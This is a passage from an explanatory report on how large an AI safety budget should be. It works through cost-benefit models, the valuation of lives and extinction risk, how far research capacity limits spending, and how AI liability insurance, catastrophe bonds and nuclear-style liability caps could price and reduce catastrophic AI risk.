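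The pessimistic group spends more because each dollar removes less of the risk, so a large preventable risk remains after the first $15 billion. At the weaker effectiveness, it spends about $350 billion over the decade to prevent $500 billion of expected loss, compared with $150 billion to prevent $950 billion at the original effectiveness.

| Effectiveness constant (k), per year | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
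|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (ten times as effective) | $0.35 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $5 billion (worked case) | 0 | $3.5 billion | $15 billion |
| $50 billion (a tenth as effective) | 0 | 0 | $35 billion |
| $500 billion (a hundredth as effective) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimistic group would spend money only if safety work were ten times as effective as in the worked case. For the other two groups, the budget is small when the work is cheap and effective, grows as the work gets harder, and then falls to zero once even the first dollar is not worth spending. If safety research is less productive than its supporters believe, the right budget could therefore be either larger or smaller.

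The best budget has an upper limit, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002 for computer security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent (1/e) of the expected loss it protects against. The same limit applies to the preventable loss in the worked case. The pessimistic group expects to lose $100 billion a year that spending could in principle prevent, so its best budget is at most about $37 billion a year, or 18 percent of development cost, whatever the value of k. For the middle group the limit is $3.7 billion, barely more than its budget in the worked case. The limit is useful because it can be calculated without estimating effectiveness, although the calculation still requires the probability, the loss and the preventable fraction.

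No one has measured how effective safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this the central unknown in a model of how regulators might slow AI development. Safety research could even increase risk. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) points out that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If safety research speeds up capability research enough, more spending raises the risk, and the worked case's formula does not allow for that.

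### Putting a price on a risk of death

The worked case values two million deaths at $10 million each. This figure is not a measure of any particular person's worth. The U.S. Coast Guard explains in a memo that its higher figure of $13.2 million reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, such as $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If 100,000 people each pay $132, together they pay $13.2 million and can expect to prevent one death among them.

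Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways economists estimate the value of a statistical life. They ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or they observe what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* provides for yearly updates to reflect changes in prices and real incomes, so the same catastrophe counts as a larger loss as a country gets richer.

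Governments can decline to apply the method. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency will stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life and returned to a method consistent with other agencies', citing, among other reasons, weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules it wanted. An AI safety budget based on a very large number of deaths valued at $10 million each invites the same suspicion, so its assumptions have to be visible.

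### Jones's model

Jones applies this value to human extinction. The model describes a representative person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

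where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption today and β discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition, which is the marginal rule written in terms of satisfaction:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would bring. The right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the same dollar would buy. Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to estimate:

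s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and the elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and a cautious η of 0.01. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so if a life is valued at $10 million, v is about 180. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8 percent, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP on safety could be worthwhile.

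The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with the same kind of risk curve as the worked case. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is preventable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. Jones also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. The resulting budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

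| Change from Jones's baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is preventable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of preventable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of preventable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

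As in the worked case, the two effectiveness rows show that spending is highest at the middle value and lower when safety work is much less or much more effective. In the last row, Jones adds a future population the size of today's and values each of those lives twice as highly because newborns have longer to live. Even this limited concern for the future nearly doubles the budget.

Because many inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Across ten million runs, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the preventable fraction from 0 to 100 percent and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Other inputs also varied. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Counting one future generation raised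 the average to 18.4 percent and lowered the share of runs with a zero budget to 15 percent. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2 to 10 percent had a similar effect, with an average of 20.7 percent.

The zero results come from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent, or if either the preventable fraction or the effectiveness is a fifth of its baseline value. Jones chose the distributions, so the one-third figure does not mean there is a one-third chance that safety spending is worthless. The average is also not necessarily the right budget, because each run finds the best amount for someone who already knows the inputs.

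### A problem with the size of the answer

The baseline answer fails a check against the marginal rule. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending a full year's GDP in the baseline would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That would cost about $85,000 per American, but at $10 million a life, reducing someone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point is worth only $25,000.

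The recommended budget also costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at today's income, but it cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Putting Jones's baseline values into the worked case's formula gives a best budget of zero, because the first dollar prevents only about 40 cents of loss.

The discrepancy appears to come from the units of time. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of income as a single unit, so it counts the cost of a decade's spending as if it were one year's. In Jones's equation, counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With this correction, the 15.8 percent answer would require a risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. If the other baseline values are unchanged, safety spending is worthwhile only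 when the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

If the spending lasts a decade, the rough estimate of 1.8 percent needs the same correction, which reduces it to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year. It stays above zero because a fixed elasticity implies that the first dollars are extremely productive. In the full model, by contrast, the effectiveness constant is so large that the thousandth billion dollars removes nearly as much risk as the first. Research fields often have some cheap and valuable early projects, so the full model probably understates what a small budget could do. Even so, the model does not support spending a large part of GDP on a 1 percent risk unless safety work is considerably more effective than the baseline assumes.

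### Why the answer need not fit inside an AI budget

One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford business school article on Jones's work. That is more than one and a half times the $200 billion development budget in the worked case. The uncorrected figure, 15.8 percent of GDP, would be about $4.9 trillion, more than 24 times that budget. Even the corrected rough estimate, 0.18 percent of GDP, is about $56 billion, or 28 percent of the budget.

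A safety budget can reasonably exceed the cost of the technology. The marginal rule compares safety spending with the loss it prevents, regardless of what developers spend on chips and salaries, and a cheap technology can threaten an enormous loss. If the right safety budget is larger than the whole industry's spending, a fixed percentage of that spending cannot cover it, and the rest has to come from outside the industry.

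A larger loss does not always lead to a budget on that scale. Suppose the catastrophe in the worked case would kill the entire American population, a loss about 170 times as large as the original $20 trillion, while k stays at $5 billion. The three groups' best budgets become about $18 billion, $29 billion and $41 billion a year, or 9, 15 and 20 percent of development cost. The optimistic group now has a reason to spend. With stakes this high and work this effective, the groups' hundredfold disagreement about probability makes the highest budget only about 2.3 times the lowest.

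### Whether small risks can price extinction

A value of life estimated from risks of 1 in 100,000 may not hold for a risk of 1 percent, which is a thousand times as large. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than annual US GDP per person. A person who has already given up much of their income will pay less for the next reduction in risk. Jones's model allows for this by making each dollar of consumption more valuable as consumption falls. But people asked to accept a large risk may demand far more than $10 million per expected death, and no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. The $10 million figure could therefore be too high or too low for large risks.

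Adding up the values of individual lives may also understate the loss from extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once than to an equal danger that strikes individuals independently, because survivors of the second can have children. They calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later. This figure is a limit on what safety is worth rather than a budget, because it assumes that the spending buys complete safety, and they do not estimate what any actual spending would achieve.

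Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that the public values preventing extinction at the sum of the individual lives saved. Chevalier tests this with spending on asteroid defence, since asteroids can also destroy a city or a civilisation. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion since 2015 on detecting and deflecting them. Chevalier guesses that this halved the danger, reducing the chance of losing the American population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is equivalent to saving roughly 4,000 lives at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life.

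If the worked case used $750,000 per death, the loss would fall from $20 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The middle group's budget would be zero, and the pessimistic group's would fall to about $2 billion a year. But low spending on asteroids does not prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 percent of American adults opposed a role for NASA in asteroid defence, and suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Governments may also spend too little because each hopes that another will pay. Deflecting an asteroid would protect every country, whatever it contributed, as would preventing an AI catastrophe.

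Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence of how much people will give up to avoid a risk of death. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that large sacrifices are possible, but it doesn't support valuing a life at $10 million. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person, so even if the sacrifice had removed the entire 0.3 percent risk, it would have cost only about $1.1 million per death prevented. Jones acknowledges there is little reason to think the country spent the right amount.

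Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic also reduced their own risk most. Someone who pays for AI safety research, however, gets no more protection than a neighbour who pays nothing. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that Covid's deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the nature of an investment in AI safety is much less clear. Lashkari also asks about disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. A budget based only on the value of a statistical life would leave out these losses.

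### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Some longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't act on this argument, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and most voters would reject that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

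Their calculation concerns events that would kill at least five billion people, and it covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. From published estimates they derive a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. They propose a package of measures for the US government that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The steps are as follows:

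1. An event that killed five billion of the world's nine billion people would kill each American with a probability of at least five ninths. A reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of such an event therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
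4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package's benefit exceeds its cost by $246 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if only they were counted. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction, which puts the benefit at more than five times the cost. Also valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a discount rate of 3 percent raises the ratio above 20.

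Shulman and Thornley use cautious values for life and discounting, so their argument is hard to dismiss on those grounds. It depends mostly on the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they argue is easy to achieve but do not derive from the effects of each measure. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would not be worth its cost under their cautious assumptions.

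The calculation also gives little guidance on how much should go to AI. Its itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, mostly for pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On its cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Many people who doubt the higher estimates of AI risk could accept a reduction of that size. But $1 billion a year is only half a percent of development cost in the worked case, and showing that this amount is worth spending does not show where spending should stop. The benefit-cost ratio for a whole package is an average, so it can be well above one even when the last measures added are a poor use of money.

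### How much money the field could use

A formula can produce a budget too large for any organisation to spend well. DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a column reprinted from the New York Times, compares Jones's figure of about $300 billion a year with an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. Spending would have to rise about 3,000-fold, and the column notes that Jones does not suggest how to spend the money. The estimate probably misses much of what companies spend internally, but even a hundredfold increase would be hard to manage in a few years.

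The supply of researchers is one bottleneck. If the number of full-time staff in technical AI safety kept growing by 21 percent a year, the rate given earlier, it would take about 12 years to grow tenfold. Higher pay could attract researchers from other fields sooner, but they would need experienced people to train and supervise them. AI systems that do research could ease this bottleneck, because buying compute takes less time than developing experienced researchers.

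In the worked case, suppose that half of every dollar above $5 billion a year goes to projects that achieve nothing because there are too few people to run them properly. The middle group's budget stays at $3.5 billion, which is below that threshold. The pessimistic group's best budget rises from $15 billion to $18 billion a year, while the useful part of it falls to about $11.5 billion. If the field could use nothing beyond $5 billion, its best budget would be exactly $5 billion. Evidence that some money would be wasted therefore doesn't prove that a budget is too large, but evidence that the budget exceeds a firm limit on what the field can use does.

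Such limits also change over time. Both Jones's model and the worked case keep spending constant for the whole decade, but a field that is short of people might do better to spend first on training and laboratories and expand its research later. Lashkari objects similarly that information about the likely disaster will arrive while society is still deciding how far to adopt AI. A single choice at the start can't take that information into account.

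The price of chips can understate what society gives up when compute goes to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer with a fixed supply of chips, so extra safety compute must come from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers deprives them of services now, and taking it from capability research delays better models. In the model's main scenario, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during a period of rapid AI progress. If safety research gets that compute mostly early in the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, so they do not fill the gap in measured evidence on how well safety research works.

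Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. Jones's model takes that pace as given. A government that delayed a dangerous model by six months might reduce the risk while adding almost nothing to recorded safety spending. The main burden would fall on the people who had to wait for the model.

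## Reading a budget from insurance prices

To do a cost-benefit calculation, someone has to estimate the probability of harm. Insurers routinely make such estimates and lose money when they are too low. If developers had to buy insurance against the harm their systems could cause, each premium would reflect an insurer's view of the risk. A developer could then set its safety budget by checking how much each extra dollar of safety spending lowered the premium.

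### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer sets a premium by starting with the expected loss on the policy and adding its expenses, such as inspecting customers and settling claims. It also adds a charge for capital, because it has to hold money in reserve for years when claims exceed premiums, and the investors who supply that money want a return.

The capital charge can be the largest part. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay out $10 million and have a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, about ten customers claim in a typical year, and more than 20 claim in fewer than one year in 500. The insurer therefore needs about $100 million of capital on top of the premiums. If investors want 5 percent a year for bearing the risk, the capital charge is $5 million.

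Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a single fault that has a 1 percent chance of appearing and would hit them all. The expected loss is still $100 million, but a bad year costs $10 billion. The capital charge rises to almost $500 million, which raises the total premium before expenses from $105 million to nearly $600 million.

A formula for pricing AI cover in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) has the same structure. The insurer multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how heavily the customer uses AI. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry, then adds a profit margin and a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once. Because few claims exist so far, Trout and colleagues suggest testing the system itself. Ordinary trials show how often it fails,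 and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave, shows how badly. Insurers already reward good results in other fields. Nuclear insurers' premiums vary by up to about 40 percent with the findings of engineering inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security.

### How a premium could set the safety budget

In the worked case, the expected loss is $2 billion, $20 billion or $200 billion a year, depending on which group of experts is right. Suppose a single developer does all the development, is liable for the full $20 trillion, and can find an insurer able to cover it. If the insurer agrees with the middle group and charges only the expected loss, the premium starts at $20 billion a year. The developer has the same reason to spend on safety as society had in the cost-benefit calculation, because the premium makes it pay the whole expected loss.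 Its best safety budget is again $3.5 billion a year, which lowers the premium to $15 billion.

Real premiums exceed the expected loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims. If the insurer charges twice the expected loss, each reduction in risk saves the developer twice as much as it would if the premium equaled the expected loss, so the developer's best safety budget rises.

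| Insurer's view of the ten-year risk | Expected loss per year without safety spending | Safety budget if the premium equals the expected loss | Safety budget if the premium is twice the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | $20 billion | $3.5 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $15 billion | $18.4 billion |

The insurer would need close to $20 trillion in reserve whether the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent or 0.1 percent. At a capital charge of 5 percent, holding that reserve would cost about $1 trillion a year, five times as much as developing the technology, and safety spending would hardly reduce the cost. Most of the premium would then depend on the size of the loss, so an observer could learn little from it about the probability.

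Competition between insurers biases premiums downward. If three insurers hold the three groups' views, the most optimistic one quotes the lowest premium and wins the contract. The developer then sees a premium of $2 billion a year and has no reason to spend anything on safety. If that insurer could cover only part of the loss, the other two would get some of the business and the average price would rise. But a low quote may reflect only one insurer's unusual confidence.

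### The judgment-proof problem

The calculation so far assumes that the developer would have to pay for all the harm. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes is judgment-proof, because bankruptcy limits what its victims can collect. If the developer in the worked case is worth $1 trillion, it loses that trillion in a catastrophe, and other people bear the remaining $19 trillion of harm.

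The developer can find its own best budget by replacing $20 trillion with $1 trillion in the formula. At a 10 percent risk, the preventable half of its expected loss is 0.5 × 10% × $1 trillion, or $50 billion over the decade. Dividing by ten times k, also $50 billion, gives 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the company's best budget is zero. The first dollar of safety spending saves it one dollar, and every later dollar saves less. At the same 10 percent risk, full liability for the $20 trillion would justify spending $15 billion a year. At the middle group's 1 percent, the first dollar saves the company only ten cents.

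Such a company also has no financial reason to insure the other $19 trillion voluntarily, since it would be paying to protect other people against losses it will never have to cover. This is the standard argument for making insurance compulsory. If the premium reflects the full risk, the company has to pay every year for a loss it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. A small effect works in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, its victims can't claim the money it has already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper for the company. At a 10 percent risk, this saves roughly ten cents per dollar spent on safety, and at lower risks it hardly matters.

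Trout nevertheless concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main problem with leading AI developers' incentives. The largest companies buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total, which Trout takes as the limit of what commercial insurers can provide. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much. Smaller developers probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. That uncertainty rests on 2025 figures, and Anthropic's revenue has since reached $11.6 billion in a single quarter. Trout expects bigger distortions from the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it.

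This conclusion holds for a $20 billion loss but not for the worked case, where the loss is $20 trillion and no developer could pay the damages in full. Compulsory insurance of $20 billion would barely help. If it paid out on top of the company's own $1 trillion, and the premium fully reflected the risk, the company's best safety budget at a 10 percent risk would rise from zero to about $100 million a year.

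### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Much of the existing insurance against AI harm is accidental. Older policies cover certain kinds of damage without mentioning AI, so they may also cover that damage when AI causes it. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 this "silent" cover made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. Insurers charge nothing extra for it, so there is no separate price for the AI risk.

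Insurers are now removing AI from liability cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts much of the industry's wording, wrote a standard clause that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the basic business cover for injuries and property damage. The clause took effect in January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the trend in August. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

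The result is confusing for buyers. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that insurers' retreat endangers the wider use of AI and proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market.

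A few specialist insurers do sell policies that explicitly cover AI. These pay for losses from causes such as false statements by a model, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits at least ten times too small for the largest business users. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover per customer by 2030 if they share data and standards.

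Anthropic's own insurance shows how far the market is from covering a catastrophe. The company warned in its October filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed uncapped promises to compensate others and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Zeballos-Roig adds, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, that no single insurer may be able to provide enough cover. The loss in the worked case is about 13,000 times as large as the copyright settlement.

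### What the published prices imply

Insurers publish few prices for AI cover. Trout gives typical rates for two related kinds of policy and, from conversations with insurers, a rough price for covering a frontier developer against catastrophes.

| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the policy limit |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 0.05–0.5% |
| Errors by technology companies | 0.3–3% |
| Catastrophic harm from frontier AI, up to a few hundred million dollars | About 6–10% |

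If insurers pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums, a price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit implies an expected annual loss of about 2.4 to 6 percent of the limit. Insurers charge extra for unfamiliar risks, so their real expectation may be lower. The range includes the forecasts reported earlier for an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which are equivalent to about 4 to 5 percent a year. However, the forecasts and the insurance prices cover different events, since a developer could face a $300 million claim without anyone dying.

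The price of a $300 million policy is also almost useless for estimating the chance of a $20 trillion loss. The insurer pays the same $300 million whether the damage is just above the limit or 60,000 times as large, so it has no reason to work out how likely the larger loss is. Applying the same rate to the whole $20 trillion would give a premium of $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion a year, at least six times the development budget.

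Low coverage limits also restrict how much safety spending a premium can encourage, because a developer will never spend more on lowering its premium than the premium costs. At a rate of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If good safety work cut that by 40 percent, the amount by which nuclear premiums differ, the developer would save $80 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of development cost in the worked case, compared with the 1.7 percent that the middle group's budget requires.

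### When compulsory insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if two conditions hold. First, companies must already be too careless for some other reason, or insurers have nothing to correct. Second, insurers must be willing and able to reduce that carelessness by more than moral hazard increases it.

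Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare, large accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers' demand for safer products already gives developers some reason to prevent accidents that harm customers. Results are best when one specialised insurer covers a few large companies, because it can afford to study each one closely and no competitor can win them over after it has paid to make them safer. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, also helps. If companies pay only for negligence, an insurer with all the business may prefer low industry standards, because companies that meet a low standard win their cases.

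Trout uses these conditions to compare two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy | Many developers and business users | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for extreme harm | Allowed | Forbidden |
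| Insurance from a subsidiary the developer owns | Allowed | Forbidden |

Under the first design, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude the worst harms and learn about the rest only as claims come in. Under the second, an insurer would have billions of dollars at stake in a few companies and a strong reason to examine them. But the ordinary market would probably offer no cover beyond about $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers refused.

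In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also argues for a mutual. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Members would have a reason to watch each other because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Both Trout and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 paper.

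Compulsory payments encourage safety only if safer companies pay less. American oil companies pay a fixed tax per barrel into a fund that compensates the victims of spills. A careful company pays the same rate as a careless one, so Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for preventing harm.

### Catastrophe bonds and damages for near misses

Insurers can pass some of their risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes towards the claims. Otherwise they get it back when the bond expires.

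The extra interest on such a bond could serve as a public estimate of the risk. In the worked case, a bond that lost everything in a catastrophe would need to pay about 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point of extra interest a year to cover investors' expected losses, depending on which group's risk estimate they believed. In practice, investors also want a reward for bearing an unfamiliar risk. If that reward were 3 percentage points, the bond would pay 3.01 points of extra interest under the optimistic group's estimate and 3.1 under the middle group's, and nobody could tell from the price which group investors believed.

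Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about their systems than bond buyers do, so someone would still have to carry out a costly assessment before the sale. The bonds also tie up the full amount of cover in advance, so an issue large enough for the worked case would lock up $20 trillion. In the cyber market, they provide only about 0.5 percent of cover.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who contributed to Trout and colleagues' report, wants courts to act before a catastrophe bankrupts the developer. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation for the harm done, to reflect what might have happened.

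Suppose that near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, and that each one costs the developer $200 billion, a hundredth of the $20 trillion loss from a catastrophe. The developer's expected damages then equal the full expected loss from catastrophes. Under the middle group's estimate, the developer can expect one near miss in the decade. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for that, so it would have a reason to spend the full $3.5 billion a year on safety. Under the pessimistic group's estimate, it can expect ten near misses without safety spending. These would cost $2 trillion, so bankruptcy would again limit what it pays.

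The figure of 100 is hard to set because a court would have to decide how close an accident came to a catastrophe, which brings back the dispute about probability that insurance was meant to settle. A developer facing damages of $200 billion would also have a strong reason to hide its accidents. Weil would expand punitive damages, but some scholars would limit or ban them because they make liability harder to insure.

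### Nuclear power as a precedent

The United States has used insurance to manage a rare and very large risk since 1957. Electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations without cover, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and directed legal claims at the operators of the reactors. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of compensation:

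1. Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so.
2. All nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, whichever of them had the accident.
3. The government is responsible for losses beyond that.

The cap on the industry's liability is therefore about $13.5 billion. It makes the risk insurable but weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because a $500 billion disaster costs the industry no more than a $13.5 billion one. With the same cap in the worked case, the first dollar that a developer facing a 10 percent risk spent on safety would save it a little over one cent.

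The insurers responded to the Act by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Its ratings agree fairly well with the findings of the government's safety regulator. It is unclear from the ratings how much the pool itself improved safety, since the regulator was also inspecting reactors and enforcing rules. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957.

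The nuclear industry also provides the best evidence that insurance prices can contain useful information about rare accidents. In 1981, researchers inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of one reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared both estimates with actual accidents, and the insurers' estimate was more accurate, according to Trout. The two estimates differed fiftyfold, almost as much as the groups in the worked case. But damage to a reactor core is far more common than a disaster that exceeds the cap, so the comparison tested the insurers only on the part of the risk they covered.

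The cap also gives the industry a hidden subsidy, equal to the expected losses above $13.5 billion that operators would otherwise have to insure. Its size depends on the disputed accident rate. If one in every 100 accidents with serious core damage caused $100 billion of harm above the cap, the subsidy for each reactor would be $2.5 million a year at the insurers' rate and $50,000 at the government report's rate. These figures only illustrate the method, since the share of accidents that would exceed the cap is an assumption.

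Trout and colleagues note that the government has so far made a modest profit from the system. The system may still include a subsidy, since someone who insures a house against fire for one dollar a year also makes a profit until the house burns down. A government that offered AI developers a similar guarantee would need to charge them for the expected loss above the cap, or the public would pay part of the cost of developing AI.

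### Where prices fail

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to learn from, but Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and could require the same for severe AI risks. Trout's review of past cases gives this some support. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover for one Chicago airport rose more than 275-fold.

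Thinking about a risk in advance therefore seems to help, even when the estimates are poor. But insurers have also stayed profitable by refusing to cover the worst outcomes. Trout attributes part of the cyber insurers' good record to their exclusions and low coverage limits for catastrophes. Their success at pricing the losses they covered is therefore weak evidence that they could price catastrophes.

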